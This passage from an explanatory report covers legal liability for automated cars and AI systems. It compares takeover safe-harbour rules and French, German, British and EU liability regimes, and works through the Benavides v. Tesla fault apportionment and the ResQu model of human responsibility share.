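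According to Koopman's account in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, the duty can return to the person either when the car requests a takeover or when the person ignores warnings from the system that monitors their attention. In both cases the person has a ten-second "safe harbor" to regain control before the duty transfers. During the safe harbor, the draft statute bars any finding of negligence against them as a matter of law, so a jury could not blame them for reacting more slowly than another driver might have.

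After the ten seconds, a person who has still not intervened can be at fault. Koopman's summary adds two conditions for shared driving. The car needs effective driver monitoring, and a person is obliged to intervene only when they could reasonably be expected to know they should. In the podcast he says, for example, that if the design relies on the driver to notice a disabled fire truck with three seconds to spare, the car should track the driver's gaze and make sure they are looking at the truck.

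In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) define the person's fault narrowly because human–machine interaction is so complicated that a company could nearly always find something the person might have done better. If that were enough to defeat a claim, the company would escape liability even when its car had driven in a way that would be negligent for a human.

Ten seconds is a compromise, and Koopman himself does not treat it as always sufficient. In his 2024 article he wrote that a car would have to keep everyone safe until the driver re-engaged, which might take 10 or 30 seconds, or sometimes longer. The Jurist commentary asks whether a car could put its driver in a position from which no reasonable person could recover within ten seconds. A fixed period makes cases easier to decide, and companies can design for it. Ten seconds would be fairer as a minimum,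 with a longer period for cars whose makers encourage drivers to do something as absorbing as watching a film.

### The fire engine at 130 km/h

Suppose the car in the motorway example is travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, with a Level 3 feature driving while the person reads. At some point the car demands a takeover but does not brake, and the person does not respond before the car hits the fire engine. With the same brakes as before, the car needs about 94 metres to stop, so braking would have had to start at least 2.6 seconds before the impact to prevent it.

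For the British column below, assume that the car is authorised and has a ten-second transition period.

| Demand before impact | Distance left | Time left to start braking | UK Act | Widen and Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 361 metres | 7.4 seconds | The person is immune, and the company answers to the regulator | The manufacturer |
| 3 seconds | 108 metres | 0.4 seconds | The same | The manufacturer |
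| None | 0 metres | None | The same | The manufacturer |

Braking in response to the three-second demand would not prevent the crash, because a driver who responded after the average 2.7 seconds would still hit the fire engine at over 120 km/h. If they swerved into the next lane instead and hit another car, the test under the British Act would be whether a careful and competent driver might have done the same. A demand that arrives on impact comes too late for the person to avoid the crash, and in the podcast Koopman rejects any rule that would make them responsible from that instant.

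The ten-second demand is the closest case. The person could have prevented the crash by looking up and braking within 7.4 seconds, which many drivers would manage. Both rules protect them anyway, because the impact comes just as their time runs out. The drawback of a bright-line rule is that someone who saw the fire engine and deliberately did nothing might also escape liability. German law would probably be stricter, since a driver who saw it and waited would struggle to show that there was no undue delay.

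If regulators had approved an eight-second transition period, the British immunity would normally have ended two seconds before the impact, when it was too late to stop. The person could also argue that the car failed to deal safely with the missed handover, which seems a strong argument because the car carried on at full speed. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, the person would still have had two seconds of protection left.

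The two approaches disagree much more about a Level 2 car. In Britain the person would be the driver in all three cases, with no immunity, and a prosecutor could cite their reading as evidence. Widen and Koopman would start with the manufacturer and ask whether the car had detected that the person was reading and warned them at least ten seconds before the crash. If so, the duty of care would have returned to the person before the crash. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have relied on the person to supervise the car without checking that they were doing so.

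This arithmetic also limits what any takeover rule can achieve. To give the person a full ten seconds and still leave room to stop, the car must issue the demand at least 12.6 seconds before impact, when the fire engine is about 455 metres away. That is probably farther than most cars can reliably recognise a stopped vehicle. A maker can plan a handover for the end of the motorway or for mapped roadworks, but the car itself must brake for an obstacle that appears without notice.

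## Choosing who is liable when harm is done

If the car fails to brake for the fire engine, the injured firefighter will want compensation, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. In Britain, for example, the user-in-charge's immunity covers driving offences but does not stop an injured person from suing.

Lawmakers have dealt with control in three ways when assigning civil liability. They can make a person's liability rise with the control that person had over the system. They can decide in advance who is liable, such as a car's keeper or insurer, regardless of who was in control at the time. Or they can hold the maker liable for as long as it can still change the product.

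### Liability that rises with control

The oldest of these rules is *Article 1242 of the French Civil Code*, which makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody. Leduc (2025), in *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile*, defines the keeper of a thing as whoever has its use, direction and control. If the thing does something abnormal and causes harm, the keeper must pay even if they were not at fault. The keeper can avoid all liability only by proving force majeure, an outside event that was unforeseeable and irresistible. Fault by the victim can reduce the payment.

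The test of use, direction and control comes from a 1941 ruling, described in *Jurisprudence. Cbres Réunies, 2 décembre 1941, Franck* on the French legal site mafr.fr. A doctor named Franck had lent his car to his son, who left it parked in the street. A thief took the car, killed someone with it and was never caught. France's highest civil court held that Franck had lost the use, direction and control of the car and was therefore no longer its keeper. The victim's family received nothing. Because of results like this, the legal scholar Geneviève Viney has argued for tying custody more closely to ownership.

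Autonomous systems make the keeper harder to identify. A person who switches on a delivery robot has the use of it, but its maker wrote the software that directs it. French courts have sometimes separated custody of a thing's behaviour from custody of its structure, a distinction dating from a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders. Under that approach, the user might be liable for where the robot went and the maker for how it recognised obstacles. The victim would then have to find out which caused the harm. Leduc reports that French scholars disagree about whether the rule covers intangible things, so software without a physical body may have no keeper.

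In a resolution on robots, the European Parliament (2017) proposed linking liability more explicitly to control. Once the responsible parties had been identified, their liability would be proportional to the instructions they had given the robot and to its autonomy. The more a robot could learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility would be.

These are poor measures of control. A robot that has trained for a year may be safer and more predictable than one that has trained for a week, yet the resolution would increase the trainer's share. The resolution also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills a robot learns by itself, but did not specify who should pay for harm caused by self-taught skills. It insisted that a human must be responsible for now, but asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots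 "electronic persons" in the long run. Leduc calls that idea rather fanciful and is glad that the EU abandoned it.

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contained a draft regulation that would have placed liability on two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as the owner of a delivery robot, has a degree of control over a risk connected with the system and benefits from using it. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support.

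Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, up to a limit of €2 million for death or injury, and would have had to carry insurance. For other systems, courts would have presumed the operator to be at fault unless the operator showed that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update. Nobody could have avoided liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

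Under this draft, even slight control is enough to make someone an operator, because the draft defines control as any action that influences the system's operation and so exposes others to its risks. Flemisch and colleagues require far more influence for control. The degree of control matters only when several operators divide the cost of compensation among themselves.

Suppose a robot causes €500,000 of harm, and a court decides that its owner had 20% of the control and a separate support company had 80%. The victim could claim the full €500,000 from the owner, who could then recover €400,000 from the company. If the company were bankrupt, the owner would bear that €400,000 too. The draft therefore protects the victim from the problem in the Franck case, but at the expense of an operator who had little control.

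The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, but the Commission never proposed such a regulation.

### Liability regardless of who was in control

German law makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for deaths, injuries and property damage that arise from its operation, even when someone else is driving. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has general power over it, usually the owner. The main exceptions are force majeure and unauthorised use, but a keeper whose carelessness let a thief take the car remains liable.

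The 2017 reform that let German drivers look away from the road kept this rule and raised its limits, as Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues note in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €5 million for ordinary driving and €10 million when an automated driving function causes the harm. Drivers are also liable unless they prove that they were not at fault.

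Making the keeper liable helps victims because they do not need to know what the car was doing. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, considers the step from Level 2 to Level 3 crucial for liability, because the system then takes over watching the road. He adds that the boundary between the two levels may not always be clear. In Germany, a pedestrian hit by the car can claim from the keeper at either level.

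Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable first. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driver's seat. If the car is uninsured because the law exempts it from compulsory insurance, as it does for some public bodies and the Crown, the owner is liable instead. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

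The British rule depends slightly more on control than the German one does. It applies only while the car is driving itself, which means that no person is controlling it or needs to monitor it. At other times the victim has to prove the driver was negligent. But the same policy normally covers both situations, so the victim can usually go to one insurer and leave it to work out whether the person or the car was driving. Like the user-in-charge's immunity, the rule has no practical effect until the government approves a car as self-driving.

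Under the Act, an insurer may also refuse to compensate an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still compensates an injured stranger, but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

These rules can still make someone pay who did nothing wrong. Roussou and colleagues report that in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the driver of a Level 3 or 4 car pays compensation even when the vehicle is at fault. For fully driverless cars, the owner or manager pays and may then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

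Whether such a system makes cars safer depends heavily on the recovery stage. If insurers rarely pursue manufacturers, premiums pay for the crashes and manufacturers have less reason to prevent them. Roussou and colleagues recommend common deadlines and data formats to speed up these claims in the EU. That would help, because an insurer that cannot read a car's records may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the cost.

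### Liability while the maker can change the product

Strict product liability used to depend mostly on a product's condition when the maker released it, which works badly for a car whose software changes every month. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, ties the maker's liability to its continuing control over the product.

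The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date by one day. Older products remain under the earlier 1985 directive. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for countries to put the new rules into national law.

The directive treats software as a product and defines "manufacturer's control" over it. A manufacturer has control when it supplies a component or update, modifies the product, or allows somebody else to do any of these. It also has control as long as it can supply updates. The directive's introductory recitals add that a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one (Council of the European Union, 2024).

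This is a fairly weak form of indirect control. A carmaker cannot stop an imminent crash by sending an update days later. The definition makes more sense as a description of what the carmaker could have done in the weeks before the crash.

Continuing control removes an important defence. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Under the new directive, it cannot use this defence if the defect results from any of the following within its control:

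- software, including updates
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a connected digital service that the product needs in order to work
- a substantial modification.

Suppose a carmaker sells a car that reliably detects stopped vehicles, and an update two years later makes it worse at this. The maker cannot defend itself by pointing to the car's condition when it was new. It would also be liable if it did not provide a safety update that changes elsewhere had made necessary.

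The maker may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But the relevant time includes the period when the maker still controlled the product, so discoveries made after the sale can defeat this argument.

The directive does not itself oblige manufacturers to issue updates, but it makes them liable when harm results from the lack of a safety update they could have supplied. Because liability depends on this ability, a manufacturer could be tempted to sell products it cannot update. That would be risky, because a court might decide that a car whose dangerous software nobody can repair was defective from the start. If an owner refuses to install a safety update, the recitals treat the installation as outside the manufacturer's control.

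The directive treats learning systems similarly. According to the Council of the European Union's text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The directive does not answer Matthias's question of who is to blame for such behaviour, but it lets the injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer.

Another company can take over this liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market, because it then counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This is one of the directive's better features, because liability moves with the power to change the product.

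### From a breached duty to compensation

A breach of duty can make a claim much easier, even though strict liability does not require one. European law offers several ways to seek compensation for a breach, which differ mainly in what the claimant must prove.

| Route | What the claimant must show about the breach | What else the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty and did not take reasonable care | Harm of a kind the duty covers, caused by the breach |
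| Protective statute, as in Germany | The defendant was at fault in breaking a law meant to protect people like the claimant from this kind of harm | Harm caused by the breach |
| Fault in French law | The defendant broke a specific legal rule | Harm caused by the breach |
| Presumption of defect in the Product Liability Directive | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against this risk | Harm caused by the defect, though a court may presume the link |

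In a negligence case, breaking a regulation is usually evidence of carelessness, but the claimant may still have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, suggest focusing that argument on testing and communication. Developers cannot make a complex robot behave predictably everywhere, but they can largely control how thoroughly they test it and how clearly they explain its limits. A carmaker might be negligent because it never tested how its car responds to stationary fire engines, or because it knew the car responded badly and did not warn drivers.

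A protective statute replaces part of that argument with a written rule. To rely on that rule, the claimant must belong to the group it protects and have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A rule requiring cars to detect stopped vehicles plausibly protects a firefighter standing beside one, but a rule about paying a registration fee does not. English courts apply a stricter test and allow a claim for breach of statutory duty only if Parliament intended individuals to be able to sue.

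French law makes fault easier to establish. Leduc says that breaking a specific rule is a civil fault in itself, and expects this to apply to companies that breach their duties under the EU's AI Act. Obeying the rules counts in a company's favour but does not guarantee that a court will find it careful.

The breach must also have caused the harm. A firm that deletes its logs too early may have broken the law, but the deletion did not injure anyone. Failing to train the person overseeing the system is a more plausible cause, but the claimant must still show that a trained person would probably have prevented the harm.

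The Product Liability Directive's presumption concerns the product rather than anyone's conduct. If a car fails a mandatory safety requirement, such as the ability to stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane, the court presumes that the car was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, as a collision would be here.

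Courts must also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions during ordinary use, or when the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case. The second rule partly solves the problem of records that only the carmaker can read, because a carmaker that withholds them could lose the case.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. Someone rejected for a job by biased software therefore cannot claim under the directive, and generally has to prove that somebody was at fault or rely on another law, such as one against discrimination.

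In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

Under the proposal, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault influenced the system's output if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault and show that the output caused the damage. The defendant could have tried to disprove the link between the fault and the output.

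For high-risk systems, the relevant faults included designing a system that people could not oversee effectively and failing to monitor it according to the instructions. This would have tied liability fairly directly to a duty to maintain control. A rejected job applicant who proved that an employer had ignored the monitoring instructions would not have had to trace the failure's effect through the software.

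The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Some governments and companies had questioned whether the EU needed it in addition to the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Their doubts were reasonable for physical injuries, but the example of the rejected applicant shows why the other two laws are not a complete substitute. Leduc concludes that fault remains as hard to prove as before.

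In 2013, France's highest civil court rejected an insurance company's claim against Google, whose search engine had suggested the word "escroc" ("crook") beside the company's name. The court reasoned that the suggestions came from an automatic process with unpredictable results and that Google had not intended the statement. The claim relied on a special law about defamation and insult, so the ruling does not settle how courts should treat ordinary negligence. Leduc points out that people decide to make a system work autonomously and may be at fault in how they design or train it.

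### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

The law can also hold liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this person the "cheapest cost avoider" in 1970. The European Parliament considered a similar "risk management approach" in 2017, which would focus on whoever could minimise the risk instead of whoever had been negligent.

The economist Steven Shavell published a standard model of the argument in 1980. In its simplest form, one party can reduce the risk of an accident by spending an amount *x* on care. The accident has a probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and causes harm *h*. The total expected cost is:

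*x + p(x)h*

Under strict liability, the liable party pays for both the care and the expected harm, so it has a reason to choose the amount of care that minimizes the total cost. A negligence rule can produce the same amount of care if courts set the legal standard at that level, because a party that meets the standard does not pay for accidents.

Under negligence, a careful carmaker pays nothing for the crashes that still occur, so the price of its cars leaves out part of their cost and people use them too much. Under strict liability, the carmaker pays for those crashes, so the price includes their cost. But if victims can also affect the risk by changing how often they are on the road, Shavell found that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives about their level of activity.

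A hypothetical example shows why it matters who is liable. Suppose a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €300,000 injury during its lifetime, for an expected cost of €300. The maker could halve the risk with a €100 sensor. The driver could halve it by watching the road constantly, which would take time and effort worth €400.

| Precaution | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
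| None | €0 | €300 | €300 |
| The maker adds the sensor | €100 | €150 | €250 |
| The driver watches constantly | €400 | €150 | €550 |

A maker that has to pay for injuries will add the sensor, because it costs €100 and saves €150. A driver who has to pay will not watch constantly, because doing so costs €400 and saves only €150. Making the driver liable could still lead to the safer design if buyers understood the figures, since they would pay €100 more for a car that reduced their expected liability by €150. Few buyers can judge a car's software that well, which is a good reason to hold the maker liable.

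Smart and colleagues also report the legal scholar David Vladeck's arguments that strict liability lets manufacturers spread the cost of accidents through their prices, avoids the expense of long disputes about fault, and may encourage innovation because it is predictable. Vladeck adds that compensating people injured through no fault of their own is valuable in itself.

The main objection is that this reasoning can make people liable for accidents they had no control over. A company that can cheaply reduce a type of accident may still be unable to prevent a particular one. For example, a small company might supply a component that passed every test it could afford, then have to pay for a rare failure. The Product Liability Directive reduces this burden for small software firms by letting them agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover its costs from them, but the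 victim can still sue the small firm directly.

The economic argument is harder to apply to German keepers because they cannot rewrite their cars' software. Liability may lead them to buy safer cars, maintain them and drive less, but they cannot repair a detection fault. Their liability is better justified as a way to guarantee compensation. Compulsory insurance makes it much fairer, since a keeper who had no control over the crash normally pays premiums instead of losing their savings. Strict liability would be much harder to defend for an individual who had no insurance and no realistic right to recover from whoever could have prevented the harm.

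### The firefighter's claim

Suppose the car on the motorway has a Level 3 feature, its owner is in the driver's seat, and the car hits the fire engine without warning. The firefighter standing beside the engine suffers injuries valued at €500,000. The table shows how each rule would work if it applied to this crash.

| Rule | Who pays the firefighter | What the parties would argue about |
|---|---|---|
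| French rule on things | The keeper, probably the owner | Whether the owner or the maker had direction and control |
| European Parliament, 2017 | Mostly the maker, as the robot's trainer | How to measure training, instructions and autonomy |
| European Parliament, 2020 | The owner, as frontend operator | Whether automated cars are on the high-risk list |
| German keeper liability | The owner, through the insurer | Very little |
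| British Act of 2018 | The insurer | Whether the car was driving itself |
| Product Liability Directive | The maker | Whether the car was defective |

In reality, France has had a special law for traffic accidents since 1985, which replaces its general rule on liability for things. The driver or keeper of the car must compensate a pedestrian's injuries in full unless the pedestrian deliberately sought the harm or, in most cases, committed an inexcusable fault that was the only cause of the accident. The firefighter would therefore not have to establish who controlled the car. An injured driver has weaker protection, and Leduc suggests that one who responded too slowly to a takeover request could lose some or all of their compensation.

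Under the 2020 draft, a backend operator that also manufactured the product would have remained subject to product liability law. If the carmaker ran the car's data services, the firefighter could have claimed from the owner under the draft or from the carmaker under product liability law.

If the car had a Level 2 feature instead, the German result would stay the same. The British Act of 2018 would not apply, because the car needed someone to monitor it. The firefighter would have to show that the owner was negligent, which should be easy if the owner was looking away from the road, and the ordinary motor policy would pay.

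The level matters most under the Product Liability Directive. At Level 3, driving into a stopped fire engine without warning looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court may well presume a defect. At Level 2, the maker can reply that it designed the car for a driver who watches the road. This may not be enough, because under the Council of the European Union's text, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. If the court finds a defect, the owner's inattention does not reduce what the maker owes the firefighter.

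The fire service could not claim for the damaged fire engine under the European Parliament and Council's directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The service would have to rely on another legal basis, such as the keeper's liability in Germany.

In Germany, the firefighter could receive the €500,000 from the owner's insurer without proving what the car detected or whether the owner was watching. The insurer could then take over the firefighter's product liability claim and bring it against the carmaker. Both companies would then need to know which update the car was running, whether it detected the fire engine and what its makers knew about the fault.

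## Dividing liability when a person and a system both fail

If the insurer proves that the car's software was defective, the carmaker will probably reply that the owner was not watching the road. Both claims can be true. EU product liability rules would still make the carmaker pay the firefighter in full, but American juries often assign each party a percentage of the fault, which helps determine who pays what. A federal jury in Miami did this in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

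### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides and severely injured Angulo.

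In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. It argued that he was speeding in the dark and drove past a stop sign with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective for three reasons:

- It worked on Card Sound Road, because Tesla had not restricted it to suitable roads.
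- It checked the driver's attention through hands on the wheel and had no camera watching the driver.
- Its automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane.

The plaintiffs also said that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, and they showed the jury what its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted about self-driving cars. Tesla replied that it had given clear and repeated warnings, and that McGee had neither read nor followed them.

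Tesla's best argument was that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided this crash at McGee's speed. That argument answers the complaint about braking well, but it is weaker against the complaint about roads, because a manufacturer does not need better sensors to switch a feature off where it is unsuitable. However, the plaintiffs also had to show that such a restriction would have made a difference, and McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

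Tesla had asked the judge in *Benavides* to decide the case without a trial. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she refused, holding that a reasonable jury could find the design defective. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first of these trials with bystander victims, who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

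### Who was doing what

The plaintiffs' lawyer said the car's data showed that Autopilot was on and McGee's hands were off the wheel in his last seconds of driving. Tesla said he was holding it with one hand. If Autopilot was on and McGee was pressing the accelerator, he was probably controlling the speed while the car steered, a division of work that the label "Level 2" does not show.

The parties also disputed the crash data. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which relies on the news site Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts, reports that the car sent its video and sensor records to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that the records did not exist, and admitted having them only after forensic experts found traces of the upload. The court still rejected the claim that Tesla had withheld or destroyed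 evidence in bad faith. Even if Tesla acted in good faith, the bereaved family spent years without the best evidence of who was controlling the car.

### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla's bill was therefore:

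33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

$42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million, or about $243 million

The published figures are consistent with this calculation. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, which Tesla called excessive, and 33% of that is $23.1 million. Carrier Management (2026) gives $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, which is 33% of about $59 million.

The percentages divided only the compensatory damages. Tesla alone was liable for the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of its $243 million total, so that total is a poor guide to how much of the crash the jury thought Tesla had caused.

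The 33% reflects the jury's judgment of how serious each party's failure was, not a measurement of physical causes. The crash would not have happened if McGee had looked up, and if the plaintiffs were right about the design, it might not have happened in a better car either. Two failures can each be necessary for the same crash, so causes do not naturally add up to 100%. Another jury could reasonably have chosen 20% or 50%.

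### The challenge to the verdict

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

The jury's division of fault may affect punitive damages as well as compensation. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times its 33% share of the compensation. That would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. If the limit were based on the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

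Tesla's case then went to a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which is based on Electrek's coverage. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one limit, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

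### Several and joint liability

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share of the compensation. Under joint liability, which lawyers often call "joint and several", the injured person can collect the whole amount from any liable party. That party may then try to recover the other parties' shares from them.

Florida generally uses several liability. Tesla was the only defendant at the trial, so the judgment did not order McGee to pay the other $86.4 million. The table shows what would happen to the $129 million under each rule if the victims could collect nothing from him.

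| Rule | Tesla pays | The victims receive | Who bears McGee's $86.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | The victims |
| Joint liability | $129 million | $129 million | Tesla |

Few drivers have $86.4 million, or insurance close to that amount, so the choice of rule can matter more to a badly injured person than the jury's exact percentages. Joint liability protects victims, but it can make a company that was 1% at fault pay all the damages. Some states compromise. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole amount only if the jury finds it more than 50% responsible.

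Several liability can also weaken a carmaker's incentive to prevent crashes. In the earlier example of a €100 sensor that prevents €150 of expected harm, a maker that always pays 33% of damages would save only about €50 by installing the sensor, so it will leave it out. Punitive damages can offset this, but a jury that picks a round number such as $200 million is unlikely to correct the incentive precisely.

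### An override in Texas and two settlements

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was on, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. Avila's family sued both Tesla and the driver within a week.

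The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not decide liability, later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, pressing it "overrode" Autopilot.

The finding helps Tesla because it suggests that the driver's foot determined the car's speed, whatever he believed at the time. But Tesla could still be partly liable. According to Tesla, McGee also overrode his car's cruise control, and the jury still found the company 33% responsible. An override shows who had direct control of the speed just before a crash. The family could argue that Tesla's design or marketing confused the driver about what the car was doing, but they would need evidence that it did.

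Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could divide the fault. In 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, hit and killed Johna Story, 71, while she was directing traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. Tesla settled the resulting lawsuit in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that sun glare had caused the earlier crash, and that federal regulators are examining whether the system can recognise when glare, dust or fog is blinding its cameras. In some crashes the regulators reviewed, the system did not warn the driver in time to react.

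The case settled in September 2026 closely resembles the fire-engine example. In February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was using Autopilot on a Californian motorway when his car hit a fire truck at 70 mph, killing him and seriously injuring his brother. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the lawsuit accused Tesla of misleading Mendoza Martinez about what Autopilot could do, while Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to trial.

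The terms of both settlements are secret. The settlements may have compensated the families quickly, but they give other drivers, carmakers and insurers no guidance on how a court would have divided the fault.

### A formula for the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to calculate a person's share instead of leaving it to judgement. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* defines it as:

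human share = uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's contribution is known ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

The model measures uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The human share is 0 if an observer who knows what the machine did can always predict the result, and 1 if that knowledge does not help.

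Suppose software advises a lender to accept half of all applicants and reject the other half. The lender has the final say and departs from the advice 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. Their decisions also split evenly, so the total uncertainty is 1. The uncertainty that remains once someone knows the advice is:

−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47

The lender's share is therefore about 47%. It is much larger than 10% because someone who knows the advice still cannot tell which decisions the lender will change.

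| How often the lender departs from the advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The model also predicts that the better the machine is compared with the person, the more a rational person should rely on it and the smaller the person's share should be. In one set of calculations, the share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from harmless objects. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human will contribute much.

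### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared these predictions with what people did. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed them a machine's classification of the item. The weaker of two machines caught 69% of defects and the stronger caught 87%. Half the students had an easy version of the task, which made them about as accurate on their own as the stronger machine. The other half had a hard version, which made them about as accurate on their own as the weaker one.

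Each student made 100 decisions with each machine, the first 50 mainly for practice. The students then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

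The model was fairly accurate except when weaker students used the stronger machine. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

A second experiment gave 30 weaker students two equally capable machines. One was set to miss so few defects that it also flagged 65% of the good items. The model predicted that people would rely on this machine much less, and they did. Their measured share of responsibility was 85% with this machine and 43% with the other.

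The calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six group averages from both experiments. Correlation measures whether two figures rise and fall together, so it can be high even when they are far apart. For weaker students with the stronger machine, the model predicted 12%, but the measured shares were 46% and 43%.

Felt responsibility also correlated with the measured share (0.94), but it depended more on how good people thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. A driver's statement that "the car was in charge" may therefore reflect their opinion of the car more than who was controlling it.

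### Why the number is not a legal share

Douer and Meyer liken their measure to comparative fault, the doctrine that lets a jury split responsibility, as one did in Miami. They hope the measure can inform legal decisions, but a court that used it as a percentage of damages would get strange results.

The formula counts random departures from the software's advice toward the person's share. A lender who overrules the software whenever a ten-sided die lands on one has a share of 0.47, the same as an expert who overrules it in exactly the 10% of cases where it is wrong. A lender who always does the opposite of what the software advises has a share of 0, because the advice still predicts every decision.

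The formula also ignores fault. The weaker students took a larger share than they should have and made more mistakes as a result. A supervisor who lets every decision through without ever looking at the screen has a share of 0, although a court may condemn that failure to look. A careful supervisor who checks every decision and finds nothing wrong also has a share of 0.

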